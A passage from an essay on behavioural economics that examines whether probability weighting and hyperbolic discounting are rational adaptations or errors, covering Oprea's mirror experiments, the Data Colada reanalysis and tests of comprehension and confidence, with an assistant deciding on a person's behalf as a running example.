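Utility-weighted sampling makes this person about three times as likely to buy the ticket. Across both choices, it still saves them more than 4 dollars. But if they met five or more such tickets for every gamble of the first kind, they would do better to sample at the true frequencies.

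The same process can look like distorted probability weighting. When someone chooses between a 1% chance of $100 and a sure $1, winning and losing come to mind equally often. The model adds noise to how the mind represents value, which can easily make a $1 shortfall look like a gain but almost never makes a $99 gain look like a loss, so the noise tips the count towards the gamble. When the choice is between a 99% chance of $100 and a sure $99, it tips the count towards the sure amount. To an analyst, the person would appear to overweight long shots and underweight near-certainties, although neither pattern loses the person money on average, because the options in each choice have the same expected value.

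The evidence for the theory is mixed. Lieder and colleagues cite experiments by Christopher Madan and others in which people recalled extreme outcomes more readily than equally common moderate ones and overestimated how often they had occurred. On 60 choices with stated odds, the model's mean squared error was 0.0266, compared with 0.0837 for cumulative prospect theory, but a version of prospect theory with random choice had a lower error, 0.0116. The fitted model also failed to reproduce the results of some Allais-type experiments in which both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. People tend to underweight rare outcomes when they learn the odds from experience. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that making a rare outcome extreme reduces this underweighting, but that rarity has a considerably larger effect.

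Lieder and colleagues conclude only that these biases could be resource-rational "in principle". They estimated the number of samples from people's choices and did not measure how much time and effort a sample takes. If imagining another outcome takes little of either, a rational person would imagine many more. Ten samples best fitted choices with stated odds. With that number, the chance of buying the ticket falls from 32% to about 13%, ignoring noise.

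### Rules that fit their usual surroundings

Which kind of sampling is better depends on the choices a person usually faces. This is the central idea of ecological rationality, which holds that simple rules work well when they exploit regularities in the environments where people use them. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, its best-known advocate, argues that researchers see bias too readily because they set artificial tasks, compare people's answers with a textbook rule and count the differences as defects.

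Lieder and Griffiths list several supposed fallacies, including the gambler's fallacy, that later analyses explained by a mismatch between the laboratory task and people's usual environment, or between their goals and those the experimenter assumed. For instance, large prizes are usually unlikely outside the laboratory, so someone who doesn't know the odds can reasonably infer from a large prize that the chance of winning is small. The same inference would be unreliable in an experiment that pairs prizes and odds at random.

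A rule that works well in one environment can still lead to bad decisions in another, and someone may have designed the second environment deliberately. Dwelling on rare, important outcomes may help people drive safely, for example, but lead them to lose money on lottery tickets. Lottery companies choose their prizes with some idea of how buyers will respond.

### Doubt about whether a reward will arrive

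Steep discounting has a similar defence. Suppose a promised reward can fall through at a constant hazard rate λ, so the probability that it survives a delay of t is e^(−λt). Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting* that this survival function is also a discount function, because a reward with a 60% chance of surviving the wait is worth 60% of the same reward now. A person who knows λ discounts exponentially.

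People seldom know λ. In a 1998 paper, Peter Sozou represented their uncertainty by an exponential distribution with density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), whose average is k. Averaging the survival probability over all possible hazard rates gives

D(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. This is the hyperbolic discount function. The rate of discounting falls with delay because a promise that lasts a long time was probably a safe one, so one more month adds little risk.

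With k = 0.25 a month, as in the earlier example, the person chooses 100 dollars now over 120 dollars in a month, but plans to wait for the 120 dollars if both payments are a year further away. Here, both choices come from correct reasoning about risk.

But the derivation doesn't justify abandoning the plan. After the promise has held for 12 months, the person should lower their average estimate of the hazard from 0.25 to 1/(4 + 12), or about 0.06. The 120 dollars, now a month away, are then worth about 113, so the person should keep waiting. A rational person would take the 100 only if the year's evidence had become irrelevant, for example because someone new had taken over the debt.

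A k of 0.25 also implies that the person expects one promise in five to fail within a month. That may be reasonable for a loan to an unreliable friend but hardly for a bank transfer. Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize “Irrational” Temporal Preferences*, appeal to the hazard rates people believe they face. Such beliefs can make steep discounting coherent, but the discounting is sensible only if the beliefs are sensible.

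### When giving up is the best plan

People sometimes abandon a plan for good reasons. McGuire and Kable argue in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* that someone with stable preferences and accurate judgement may stop waiting for a reward because they don't know when it will come.

Suppose a bus gets a person home in 5 minutes if it is running normally and in 60 if it has broken down. The two are equally likely, and the person can't tell which is the case. Walking takes 30 minutes. Waiting for the bus however long it takes averages 32.5 minutes, and waiting 5 minutes and then walking if no bus has come averages 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 35 = 20. Leaving after 5 minutes was therefore part of the best plan from the start, though an onlooker might think the person ran out of patience.

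In a talk with the same title, Kable offers this kind of explanation for people who give up diets, start smoking again or stop going to the gym. Behavioural economists usually attribute these lapses to hyperbolic discounting or present bias. The new explanation works best where a lack of progress is informative. A dieter who has lost no weight after two months has learned that success may be a long way off. A former smoker who lights a cigarette after a bad day has probably learned little about the benefits of quitting. The explanation does not apply to the 120 dollars, because they arrive on a fixed date.

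### One distortion that offsets another

A bias can also be useful when it offsets another. Herold and Netzer (2015), in *Second-best Probability Weighting*, imagine an agent that is offered random gambles, each with one possible gain and one possible loss. The agent does best by accepting every gamble with a positive average payoff. But it has the S-shaped value function of prospect theory, which compresses large gains and losses more than small ones. When a gamble's average payoff is near zero, the less likely outcome is also the larger one, so the agent undervalues it. Giving extra weight to small probabilities compensates for this.

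Suppose the agent values each gain or loss at the square root of its size, and a gamble offers a 10% chance of gaining 90 and a 90% chance of losing 8. The gamble gains 1.8 on average. If the agent uses accurate probabilities, the gain counts for 0.10 × 9.49 = 0.95 and the loss for 0.90 × 2.83 = 2.55, so it refuses. If it also takes the square root of the odds, 1 to 9 becomes 1 to 3, and it treats the 10% chance as 25% and the 90% chance as 75%. The gain then counts for 2.37 and the loss for 2.12, so the agent rightly accepts.

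With these formulas, the two distortions cancel for every gamble of this type. Herold and Netzer prove that they cancel perfectly only if the value functions for gains and losses are power functions with the same exponent. In other cases, the best weighting still overweights small probabilities, at least when gains and losses count equally, but some mistakes remain. They call this weighting a "second-best" solution and warn that correcting it alone could make choices worse.

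This defence doesn't cover the ticket buyer, whose utility is linear and leaves nothing to offset. An agent with both square roots would treat the 5% chance as almost 19%, compared with the buyer's 13%. It would still decline the ticket, because a gain of 90 dollars would seem only three times as large as a loss of 10.

If the theory is right, people with more sharply curved value functions should also have more sharply bent weighting curves. Using published estimates for 45 countries, Herold and Netzer found a correlation of 0.23 for gains and 0.02 for losses. They call this promising, but it is weak support. They also take the value function as given. Evolution could in principle have straightened both curves. But they argue that small improvements to one trait at a time are much more likely than a complete redesign, so evolution may never have removed both distortions.

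### Extra caution about estimated odds

Peters, in *Probability weighting and Ergodicity Economics*, denies that weighting is a misperception. An experimenter may know the odds, but people elsewhere have to estimate them by counting. If something happened on 68 of 680 occasions, the best estimate of its probability is 10%, but a count of 68 has a standard error of about 8. Peters suggests that a careful person adds one standard error to every probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

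w = (p + √p) / c

The formula raises the probabilities of rare events by the largest proportion, which produces an inverted-S curve when Peters applies it to continuous distributions. For the ticket, it turns 5% into about 12%, close to the buyer's 13%.

The match is less impressive than it looks because the formula ignores how many draws the person has seen. The standard error of a probability estimated from N draws is roughly √(p/N), so for the ticket the formula applies to someone who has seen a single draw. After 100 draws, the same caution would raise 5% to only 6.5%.

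Peters's second explanation comes from ergodicity economics, which studies how one person's wealth grows over time instead of averaging over many possible outcomes. Suppose a coin toss raises a person's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The average result is a gain of 5%, but one head and one tail leave the person with 90% of their starting wealth (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). An analyst who assumes that people maximize average wealth might conclude that someone who refuses this bet overweights the chance of tails.

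Neither explanation does much to justify buying the ticket. A cautious person would raise the probability of losing, not of winning. Peters sums up the argument with a surfing rule, "if in doubt, don't go out", which here would mean not buying the ticket. Buying tickets that pay back half their price on average also shrinks a person's wealth over time. People who estimate odds from their own experience, as Peters describes, tend to underweight rare events.

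Peters can reply that participants in experiments may not understand or trust the odds they are told, as BEAST also assumes. He adds that whether the experimenter's model or the participant's is correct doesn't matter for explaining the curve. But an assistant has to act on one of these models.

### From the best procedure to the best choice

In each of these defences, the conclusion that a bias is optimal depends on a goal, a limit on the person and an environment.

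| Defence | Goal | Limit | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility-weighted sampling | High expected utility | Time to imagine only a few outcomes | Rare outcomes often matter a great deal |
| Uncertain hazard | The most reward on average | Unknown risk of losing the reward | Promises fail at a constant rate |
| Giving up the wait | The most reward for the time spent | Unknown arrival time | A long wait is a sign of a longer one |
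| Second-best weighting | Biological fitness | A fixed, S-shaped value function | Gambles with one gain and one loss |
| Caution about estimates | Safety, or growth over time | Few observations | People learn odds by counting |

An assistant doesn't share most of these limits. The buyer may only have time to imagine two outcomes at the counter, but software can multiply 5% by 100 dollars with almost no computation. When the computational cost in Lieder and Griffiths's formula is close to zero, the best procedure is the one with the best result. If the buyer does use utility-weighted sampling, they are trying to maximize expected utility. An assistant with the same aim should decline the ticket, assuming utility is linear in dollars, so the argument that excuses the buyer's purchase is also a reason for the assistant not to repeat it.

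We can call a choice improvable if a fully informed planner with the person's own values and perfect calculation would change it, even if the choice was sensible given the effort that thinking takes. Buying the ticket is improvable in this sense, and we can say so without blaming the buyer. If someone takes 100 dollars now because they reasonably doubt a later payment, that choice is also improvable if the assistant knows the payment is guaranteed.

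If the assistant chooses for Herold and Netzer's agent, it can ignore both distortions, but if it only persuades the agent to use the true odds, the agent will start refusing good gambles. For people who must decide for themselves, Lieder and Griffiths recommend teaching simple rules that suit their limits instead of the usual training in logic and probability. They warn that a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items in mind might be disastrous for someone who can hold four.

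The goal is harder to settle. Herold and Netzer measure payoffs in biological fitness, such as the expected number of offspring, and a person who has decided not to have children has no reason to adopt that goal. A weighting curve that evolved to serve it could work against that person. Suppose the square-root value function accurately records how much gains and losses matter to someone. Then they were right to refuse the gamble for 90, and the bent weighting makes them worse off by leading them to accept it. Whether the weighting corrects a mistake or causes one therefore depends on whether the value function is a preference, which is the original problem of separating preference from error.

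Researchers can also invent the limits too easily. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that the approach does not restrict what counts as a constraint. Researchers can appeal to time in one task, memory in another and attention in a third, and so end up with "just-so" stories. In the extreme case, an analyst could assume that whatever procedure a person uses takes no resources and that every other procedure takes an enormous amount. Any behaviour would then be resource-rational for any goal, much as the indifferent planner fits any reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

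Lieder and Griffiths recognize the danger of explaining irrational behaviour by assuming limits people don't have. They want researchers to measure processing speed and memory separately, and to test each model on findings it was not built to explain. These checks would rule out the extreme case, but the analyst would still have to decide, before deriving the best procedure, whether u counts only dollars or also the buyer's week of hope.

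## Do the same patterns appear when there is no risk and no delay?

The ticket buyer can enjoy a week of hope only because they don't know how the draw will turn out. An experimenter can remove the draw but keep the same arithmetic. Suppose 5 of 100 boxes contain 100 dollars each and the rest are empty. If the buyer receives the contents of one box picked at random, they have the ticket's 5% chance of 100 dollars. If they instead receive a hundredth of the total in all the boxes, they get 5 dollars for certain.

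The version in which every box counts is a mirror task, which has a certain, immediate payoff but needs the same arithmetic as a risky or delayed task. Anyone who prefers more money to less should value it at 5 dollars, whatever they think about risk. A buyer who pays 13 dollars for it loses 8 dollars, and a love of long shots can't explain the purchase because the payoff is certain. If people value the mirror and the lottery alike, the error they make in the mirror probably affects their valuation of the lottery too.

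### Lotteries without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, ran this comparison with 184 online participants, and with another 489 in variations and an earlier run. Each participant valued 12 sets of boxes as lotteries and the same 12 as mirrors. Some valued the lotteries first and others the mirrors first, and nobody knew in advance that the rule would change.

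In ten of the sets, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 of the 100 boxes contained a gain or a loss of 25 dollars. Participants worked down a list of choices between the set and a sure amount, which changed by a dollar with each row. The row where they switched gave their valuation. One participant in five received a bonus based on a randomly chosen row.

With lotteries over gains, participants on average valued the lottery at more than its average payout when 10 or 25 boxes held money, and at less when 75 or 90 did. With losses, the pattern reversed. An inverted-S weighting curve describes these valuations. Participants showed the same pattern with the mirrors. They valued 10 boxes of $25 at more than the $2.50 that the mirror pays, and 90 boxes at less than $22.50. By Oprea's measure, the pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

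The last two sets tested loss aversion. Half the boxes contained a loss of 10 or 15 dollars and half contained a gain, and participants said how large the gain had to be for them to choose the set over nothing. In the lotteries, they required a gain of between 1.5 and almost 2 times the loss. They also required too large a gain in the mirrors, where the effect was about 80% as strong. Someone who requires a gain of 16 dollars to accept a loss of 10 will refuse a mirror with gains of 14, even though it pays 2 dollars for certain.

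The argument depends heavily on individual differences. The more closely a participant's mirror valuations followed the prospect theory pattern, the more closely their lottery valuations did too, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea classified 59% of participants as showing the pattern at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries, 22% as showing it in both but more strongly in lotteries, and only 14% as showing it in lotteries alone. Three-quarters said they had used the same or mostly similar strategies for both.

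Oprea attributes the pattern to complexity, the effort of working out what something is worth. Difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to account for most of that effort, because replacing 100 boxes with 4 made little difference. People may prefer a rough guess to thinking the problem through. Those who answered quickly, gave different answers to repeated questions or did badly on a short test of reflection showed the pattern more strongly in both tasks. When students did the experiment for five times the money, the pattern shrank in both tasks, and its size in the mirror task fell to 82% of its size in the lottery task.

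Oprea concludes from this that theories of risk preference built to explain these anomalies are "unlikely to contain much normative content" and should not guide policy. An assistant that accepted this conclusion would not treat γ = 0.61 as a reason to buy the ticket. Oprea allows that a rough guess may be the best use of someone's effort, which means many of these mistakes could be improvable without being foolish.

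### Did participants understand the boxes?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and attributed the results to confusion. Simonsohn reports on the research-methods blog Data Colada that the instructions included four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about its mirror, and that 75% of participants got at least one wrong. Among the 25% who made no errors, the median valuation of a mirror was its true value, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory. One would expect this pattern if the weighting curve reflected an attitude to risk.

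About 21% of participants also gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a small chance of a prize above a large chance of the same prize, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among those who made no comprehension errors, the figure was 12.4%.

Simonsohn suggests two ways in which confusion could make people value mirrors as if they were lotteries. Some people may have thought that the mirrors were lotteries. Others may have answered carelessly, and careless answers tend towards the middle of the list. Suppose a fifth of participants switch at a random row between 0 and 25 dollars, so that their answers average 12.50 dollars, while everyone else values the mirrors correctly. The average valuation of the 2.50-dollar mirror is then 4.50 dollars, and that of the 22.50-dollar mirror is 20.50 dollars. Small proportions would appear overweighted and large ones underweighted, even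 though four-fifths of participants made no mistake and the median valuation is correct. People who are careless in one task are likely to be careless in the other, so carelessness would also produce a correlation between the two tasks.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the result disappears only if an analyst both drops three-quarters of the sample and looks at medians. Among people with no comprehension errors, the average mirror valuation still departs from the true value in the direction of prospect theory in every task that tests the pattern. The correlation between lottery and mirror valuations also stays about as strong. Across the whole distribution, about three-quarters of departures are in that direction for both lotteries and mirrors.

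These figures don't rule out carelessness, because random answers distorted the average in the example above. On a list from 0 to 25 dollars, a random answer would be too high 90% of the time for the 2.50-dollar mirror and 75% of the time for the 6.25-dollar one. Finding that most errors go in one direction therefore isn't enough to show that people were using a particular shortcut.

Oprea has a stronger case against the idea that people mistook mirrors for lotteries. The comprehension questions were meant to teach the rule, so participants could guess freely but had to correct each wrong answer before going on. In the mirror questions that could reveal this confusion, the error rate fell by more than half from the first question to the last. Only 46% of the errors on the mirror questions were consistent with mistaking the mirror for a lottery. People who made more errors also gave lottery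 valuations further from the average payout, which confusion about mirrors can't explain. When Oprea excluded only people whose errors fitted that confusion, under several narrower definitions, even the median mirror valuation showed the pattern.

Oprea accepts in *Reply to Data Colada* that carelessness can produce the pattern, and says the mirrors were meant to detect such behaviour. If carelessness distorts someone's mirror valuations, it probably distorts their lottery valuations too, and a curve fitted to those lottery valuations then partly measures carelessness. This seems right about the people in this experiment. Simonsohn still objects that they were unusually careless, so their answers are weak evidence about the dozens of earlier studies that found the same curve in people who gave far fewer incoherent answers.

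Choices between two options avoid this problem because random answers push the results towards an even split instead of towards the middle of a list. The evidence from such choices conflicts. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. Data Colada reports a later experiment by Wu in which people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but showed no such pattern with mirrors. But only about half of Wu's participants chose the 10% lottery, so their liking for unlikely gains was modest.

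### Does this refute probability weighting?

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts the basic finding of Oprea's paper and argues that it supports prospect theory, though many readers took it as evidence against the theory. Kahneman and Tversky derived their curves from general principles of perception, such as people's greater sensitivity to changes than to levels, and these should operate with or without risk. They also did not consider the curves rational, and warned in their 1979 paper that such departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences".

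Wakker traces much of the disagreement to the word "preference". Economists often use it for whatever a person chooses, wisely or not, while Oprea uses it only for what matters to the person's welfare. So weighting can be a real feature of people's risky choices but a poor guide to what is good for them. Oprea takes a similar position in the reply to the blog, describing the experiment as support for one of two long-standing interpretations of prospect theory, not as a replacement for the theory.

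Oprea and Wakker differ more over what to do with the weighting curve. Oprea would keep it out of welfare analysis. Wakker points to a method he published with Bleichrodt and Pinto in 2001 that uses the curve to correct people's choices. The analyst estimates the utility function u and the weighting function w(p) together, discards w(p) as a bias, and recommends whatever u implies with the true probabilities. In a hybrid model, the weighting component would then be useful for identifying the bias to remove. But the method also removes any real preference for long shots.

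Some of the bend in probability weighting may also come from how researchers ask people to value lotteries. In the model in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), apparent weighting comes from the difficulty of comparing a lottery with a list of sure payments, and it can reverse if people choose from a list of probabilities instead. Suppose imprecise comparisons pull answers towards the middle of whichever list people see. Someone asked for the sure amount that equals a 10% chance of $25 then says $4.50 instead of $2.50, and seems to overweight small chances. Asked instead for the chance of $25 that equals a sure $2.50, they say 18% instead of 10%, and seem to underweight small chances. The paper cites experiments that found inconsistencies between these two methods.

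In Oprea's own data, too, asking people to state a price outright instead of working through a list changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, and the change was nearly the same for lotteries and mirrors. A hybrid model trained on prices from one kind of list could therefore reproduce them very accurately and still have learned a weighting curve that is partly a product of the list.

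### Shrinking 50 dollars

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) built a no-delay mirror of delayed payments. Instead of valuing 50 dollars paid in 12 months, participants value 50 dollars that shrinks 12 times, by 4% each time, and is paid immediately. The correct value is 50 × 0.96¹², or about 30.64 dollars. The 4% matches the monthly discounting that the researchers estimated from real choices about delay.

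In this part of the study, 500 people answered 18 problems about delayed money and the 18 matching problems about shrinking money. Some received a bonus based on their answers about shrinking money. The delayed payments were hypothetical, which let the researchers ask about waits of up to seven years and tell people to assume the money would certainly arrive.

People undervalued amounts that shrank a few times and overvalued amounts that shrank many times. Suppose someone says that $50 is worth $44 after shrinking once and $10 after shrinking 84 times, when the true values are $48 and about $1.62. The first answer implies a loss of 12% a step, and the second implies less than 2%. If the steps were months, an analyst would call this declining rate hyperbolic discounting.

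With real delays, the yearly discount rate implied by people's answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. When the money shrank in steps with no delay, the rate fell by 4.8 points for each additional 12 steps, so the effect was 86% as strong. Enke and colleagues then fitted the beta-delta model to the answers about shrinking money. The estimate of δ was 0.96, the rate they had told people to use, and the estimate of β was 0.85. Because every reward was immediate, this β reflected people's mistakes in shrinking the money, although it would normally count as present bias.

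The same people's answers to matching problems with and without delays correlated at 0.34, after adjusting for the length of the delay or the number of steps. Enke and colleagues call this one of the strongest known predictors of choices over time, and compare it to the correlation between answers to identical questions asked several months apart. But a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation, and it reflects how highly people valued the payments, not how hyperbolic their answers were. Someone who tends to switch near the middle of any list would undervalue payments that have barely shrunk and overvalue those that have almost vanished, much as careless participants may have done in Oprea's experiment.

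The study also has evidence that doesn't depend on mirrors. When the researchers wrote delays or amounts as awkward sums, such as 40 dollars as "(4×8/2) + (8×9/2) − 12", and set a time limit of 25 seconds, people's choices became more hyperbolic. A taste for immediate rewards doesn't obviously explain why harder sums would have this effect. Choices were also more hyperbolic when people gave different answers to a repeated question or doubted their own valuation. The same was true in a separate group of 500 people who chose between real food-delivery vouchers with different starting dates.

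### A way of asking that avoids the problem

The running example of the 100 and 120 dollars includes a better test of present bias, because it repeats the choice with both payments postponed by a year, which economists call a front-end delay. The payments are a month apart in both choices, so a person who treats short gaps as longer than they are will make the same mistake both times. Any change in their patience must come from something else, such as the pull of having money today.

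Enke and colleagues found that front-end delays of four to six months reduced the implied yearly discount rate for delayed money by about 4 percentage points, as present bias predicts. In the matching problems about shrinking money, the rate instead rose by nearly 4 points. Mistakes in handling the numbers therefore don't create the effect, and if people also make them in choices about real delays, they may hide part of it. The researchers recommend front-end delays for measuring present bias over money. They found present bias this way, but much less than the shape of the whole discount curve had suggested.

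An assistant therefore needs to know where its estimate of β came from. If the person planned to wait for the 120 dollars and later took the 100, arithmetic errors don't explain the change well. The evidence for present bias is much weaker if β = 0.8 came from fitting a model to the curve of their answers about many different delays. If mistakes in handling numbers multiply the person's valuations of later payments by 0.85, as they did on average in the mirrors, only a factor of 0.8/0.85, or about 0.94, is left for present bias. The 120 dollars in a month are then worth about 113 today, so the assistant should wait for them.

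### Mirrors as training data

A typical hybrid model would not reveal the difference, because modellers name its components in advance. If someone trained the neural prospect theory of Peterson and colleagues on Oprea's mirrors, with the share of full boxes in place of the probability, one of its networks would probably learn an inverted S, and the modeller would still call it a probability weighting function. Modellers would likewise still call a β fitted to shrinking money "present bias".

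Mirrors could also help such models by supplying the known rewards that one of Shah and colleagues' algorithms needs and that lotteries lack. In a mirror, the person should simply want the larger payment. A model could learn how someone handles 100 boxes when every box counts, and treat whatever that doesn't explain in their lottery choices as an attitude to risk.

Suppose the buyer values the ticket at 13 dollars and its mirror at 11, but the mirror is worth 5. Then 6 dollars of the buyer's valuation of the ticket look like error (11 minus 5), and 2 look like a taste for the gamble (13 minus 11). Subtracting the error gives a corrected price of 7 dollars, so the assistant should not pay 10 for the ticket. If the buyer had valued the mirror at 7 dollars, the error would be 2 dollars and the taste 6. The corrected price would then be 11 dollars, and the assistant should buy the ticket at 10.

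This subtraction assumes that people make errors of the same size in both tasks, which Oprea warns against assuming. In an experiment by Martínez-Marquina and colleagues, people made a common bidding mistake 20 percentage points less often when the researchers removed the uncertainty from the problem. If risk makes the same calculation harder, subtracting the mirror error removes too little, and some of the lottery error is counted as preference. If people find the mirror's odd payment rule harder to follow than a lottery, the subtraction removes too much.

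### From a mistake in the mirror to a mistake in the lottery

The argument that the lottery choices are errors works only if people knew that the mirror carried no risk. Otherwise, they may have mistaken it for a lottery and valued it as one, and their tastes would explain both answers. Oprea's data on the comprehension questions make this less likely to be the complete explanation, but Wu's experiment suggests that clearer instructions can change the result.

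For matching patterns to show that the lottery choices are mistaken, the error in the mirror must also have a cause that would be an error in the lottery. Suppose the buyer has a settled liking for long shots and, after years of buying tickets, follows the rule "a little chance of a lot is worth something extra". Faced with 5 full boxes out of 100, they might apply the rule from habit. That would be a mistake in the mirror, but in the lottery the same rule would reflect their taste, and the two valuations would still correlate across people. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) lists six explanations for matching patterns, only three of which would make the risky choices improvable.

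Oprea notes that telling people a lottery's average payout seems to change their valuations very little, which fits both accounts. Oprea expects the same information to remove most of their errors in mirrors, where the average is the answer. Someone who believes in risk preferences can say that people already knew roughly what a lottery pays and still valued it as they did. Oprea's explanation is that people would still have to work out how much they dislike or enjoy the risk, and because that is difficult, they keep guessing. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to make that part of the problem easier too, and it's much less clear how to do that than how to supply an average.

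The delay mirrors have a similar limitation. Participants are told to discount at a constant rate, and those who try to do so produce a hyperbolic curve. A hyperbolic curve therefore doesn't prove that people have hyperbolic tastes, but this result doesn't show that their real tastes are exponential. Someone deciding whether to wait a year for 50 dollars may not be applying a monthly discount 12 times. Enke and colleagues call the usual anomalies "errors to be reduced, rather than preferences to be accommodated", but the mirrors support that conclusion only with an assumption about what people would want if the calculations were easy.

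The argument gives a stronger reason to distrust a component than to make any particular correction. If the buyer arrived at 13 dollars by a rough guess, that figure is poor evidence that they value the ticket at 13. It doesn't follow that they value it at 5, because a person can guess badly and also like long shots, and Oprea does not deny that people have attitudes to risk. An assistant that ignores γ for this reason still has to find out how much the buyer would pay after thinking it through.

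## Can comprehension, confidence or reflection show which choices are mistakes?

An experimenter could try to find out what the ticket buyer would pay after thinking it through by checking whether the buyer understood the ticket, asking how sure they are about the purchase, or presenting an argument against it and seeing whether they change their mind. Bernheim and colleagues compared comprehension checks, confidence ratings and mirror tasks in seven experiments, with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

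Bernheim and colleagues wanted to find improvable choices so that an analyst could exclude them from the evidence about what a person values. They worry more about false alarms than about misses because a test used this way can only remove choices. If it misses a bad choice, another test may still catch it, but if it wrongly flags a good one, the analyst loses real evidence and may overrule the person for no reason.

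### Three ways a choice can go wrong

In their framework, a person chooses an option x from a set X. Each option leads to a distribution of consequences F(x), and a function u ranks these distributions by the person's own values. The best choice is the x that maximizes u(F(x)). A characterization failure means the person is wrong about the options or their consequences. A judgment failure means the person ranks the consequences by some other function v. An optimization failure means the person doesn't find or choose the option that ranks highest.

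A buyer who thinks that 13 tickets in 100 win, when 5 do, shows a characterization failure. A buyer who knows the odds and only wants money, but guesses the ticket's value instead of multiplying 5% by $100, shows an optimization failure. A judgment failure would require a buyer who understands the ticket, calculates perfectly and likes long shots more than they should.

Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a failure of that last kind. They consider the claim that people who drink too many sugary drinks give too little weight to their health. A researcher might show that these people never think about their health, hold false beliefs about the risks, or don't realize how illness would affect their lives. Each finding would be good evidence that they drink too much, but it would show that they misunderstand the consequences, not that they give too little weight to their health.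 If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, the researcher has no further facts to offer.

The tests therefore take a person's considered ranking as given. If the ticket buyer really ranks whole gambles by V, a test can show only whether they understood the gamble and picked the option with the highest V. Philosophers who call pure time preference irrational allege a failure of judgment, so these tests cannot support or refute that claim.

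### Did people understand what they were choosing?

The main experiment had 999 participants, who chose between bags of coloured tickets. In a typical problem, one bag paid 25 dollars for certain and the other had an 80% chance of paying 30. The sure amount was one dollar above the gamble's average payout in half of these problems and one dollar below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average would take the sure amount half the time. In other problems, the researchers multiplied both chances of winning by 0.2, so this example became a 20% chance of 25 dollars against a 16% chance of 30. Economists call it the common ratio effect when people choose the riskier bag more often after both chances shrink, and it is the version of Allais's pattern described at the start.

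Before each choice, two-thirds of the participants filled in a table with the chance of drawing each colour and the amount it paid. These participants took the sure amount 74% of the time, and they took the safer option 15 percentage points less often when both chances were smaller.

Participants made errors in 11% of the tables. They took the sure amount more often after a correct table (75%) than after an incorrect one (67%), which is the opposite of what we would expect if misunderstanding caused their caution. The common ratio effect was also larger after correct tables, at 15 points compared with 8. Excluding the choices that people misunderstood therefore makes both the caution and the common ratio effect slightly stronger.

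This would be good evidence for a preference if the tables detected most mistakes. The researchers checked this with mirror tasks, in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount and people had to work out which bag paid more. People chose correctly 97% of the time after a correct table and 65% of the time after an incorrect one, so the tables did help identify mistakes. But about a quarter of the wrong choices followed a correct table. The people who made these choices tended to pick the bag that required no calculation, so some of them may have distrusted their arithmetic.

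With lotteries, people can make more mistakes that a table wouldn't detect. Of the people who saw both versions of a lottery problem, 6% took the gamble when the sure amount was a dollar above the average payout and refused it when the sure amount was a dollar below. Such reversals are hard to defend, though they might come from near-indifference, and in three-quarters of them the person had filled in both tables correctly. People also fill in the table with the stated odds, so it wouldn't detect imprecise perception. The ticket buyer could correctly write "5%" while the number still felt like 13%.

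A comprehension check also requires the analyst to decide which facts matter to the person. Someone who buys a lottery ticket to get richer should know its average payout, but someone who buys one for a week of hope may have no use for that figure. Asking about the average could make the second buyer fail over something irrelevant to them, but without that question the analyst wouldn't notice if the first buyer didn't know it.

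### Knowledge and household investments

Comprehension also matters in *Probability Weighting and Household Portfolio Choice* (2018), in which Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues argue that probability weighting is a preference. They asked 2,702 people from a nationally representative American panel to choose between lotteries, paid most of them according to their choices, and measured how strongly each person's weighting curve bent into an inverted S. They compared these measurements with what people owned.

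In theory, someone who overweights unlikely outcomes will find a single stock with a small chance of an enormous gain more attractive, and a broad fund less attractive. Among people who held shares, those whose measured bend was one standard deviation greater had 12.8 percentage points more of their shareholdings in individual stocks, compared with an average of 45%. The individual stocks they chose also tended to be more like lottery tickets. People with a stronger bend were more likely to own no shares, so the measure doesn't only reflect a taste for risk.

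Dimmock and colleagues found that stronger weighting was weakly associated with knowing more about numbers and finance, the opposite of what we would expect if poor knowledge caused the weighting. The link between weighting and investments was also similar among people who made no errors on questions about numerical reasoning or financial literacy, and among those who knew that a mutual fund is usually safer than a single company's stock.

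These results make ignorance an unlikely explanation and show that the curve predicts decisions outside the laboratory. They are weaker evidence that the curve reflects a preference. Someone can know that a fund is safer and still perceive a 5% chance as larger than it is, and that misperception would affect both their survey answers and their investments. Treating whatever remains after the knowledge tests as a preference assumes that lack of knowledge is the only kind of mistake to rule out. Oprea's results also suggest error rather than preference, because participants who did badly on a test of reflection showed more weighting.

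### How sure are people about their choices?

A person may know that they are guessing even when an experimenter can't tell. Enke and Graeber (2023) used this idea in *Cognitive Uncertainty* to study weighting curves. They define cognitive uncertainty as a person's doubt about which decision is best for them before they know the outcome. This differs from doubt about the outcome itself, since someone could be quite sure that buying a lottery ticket is right for them while expecting it to lose.

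Enke and Graeber asked participants what a lottery was worth to them, then how certain they were, in percent, that its true value to them lay within a one-dollar window around their answer. Participants expressed some doubt in more than 80% of these decisions. The same people tended to be doubtful each time, and those who reported more doubt also gave more variable answers when they faced the same problem again.

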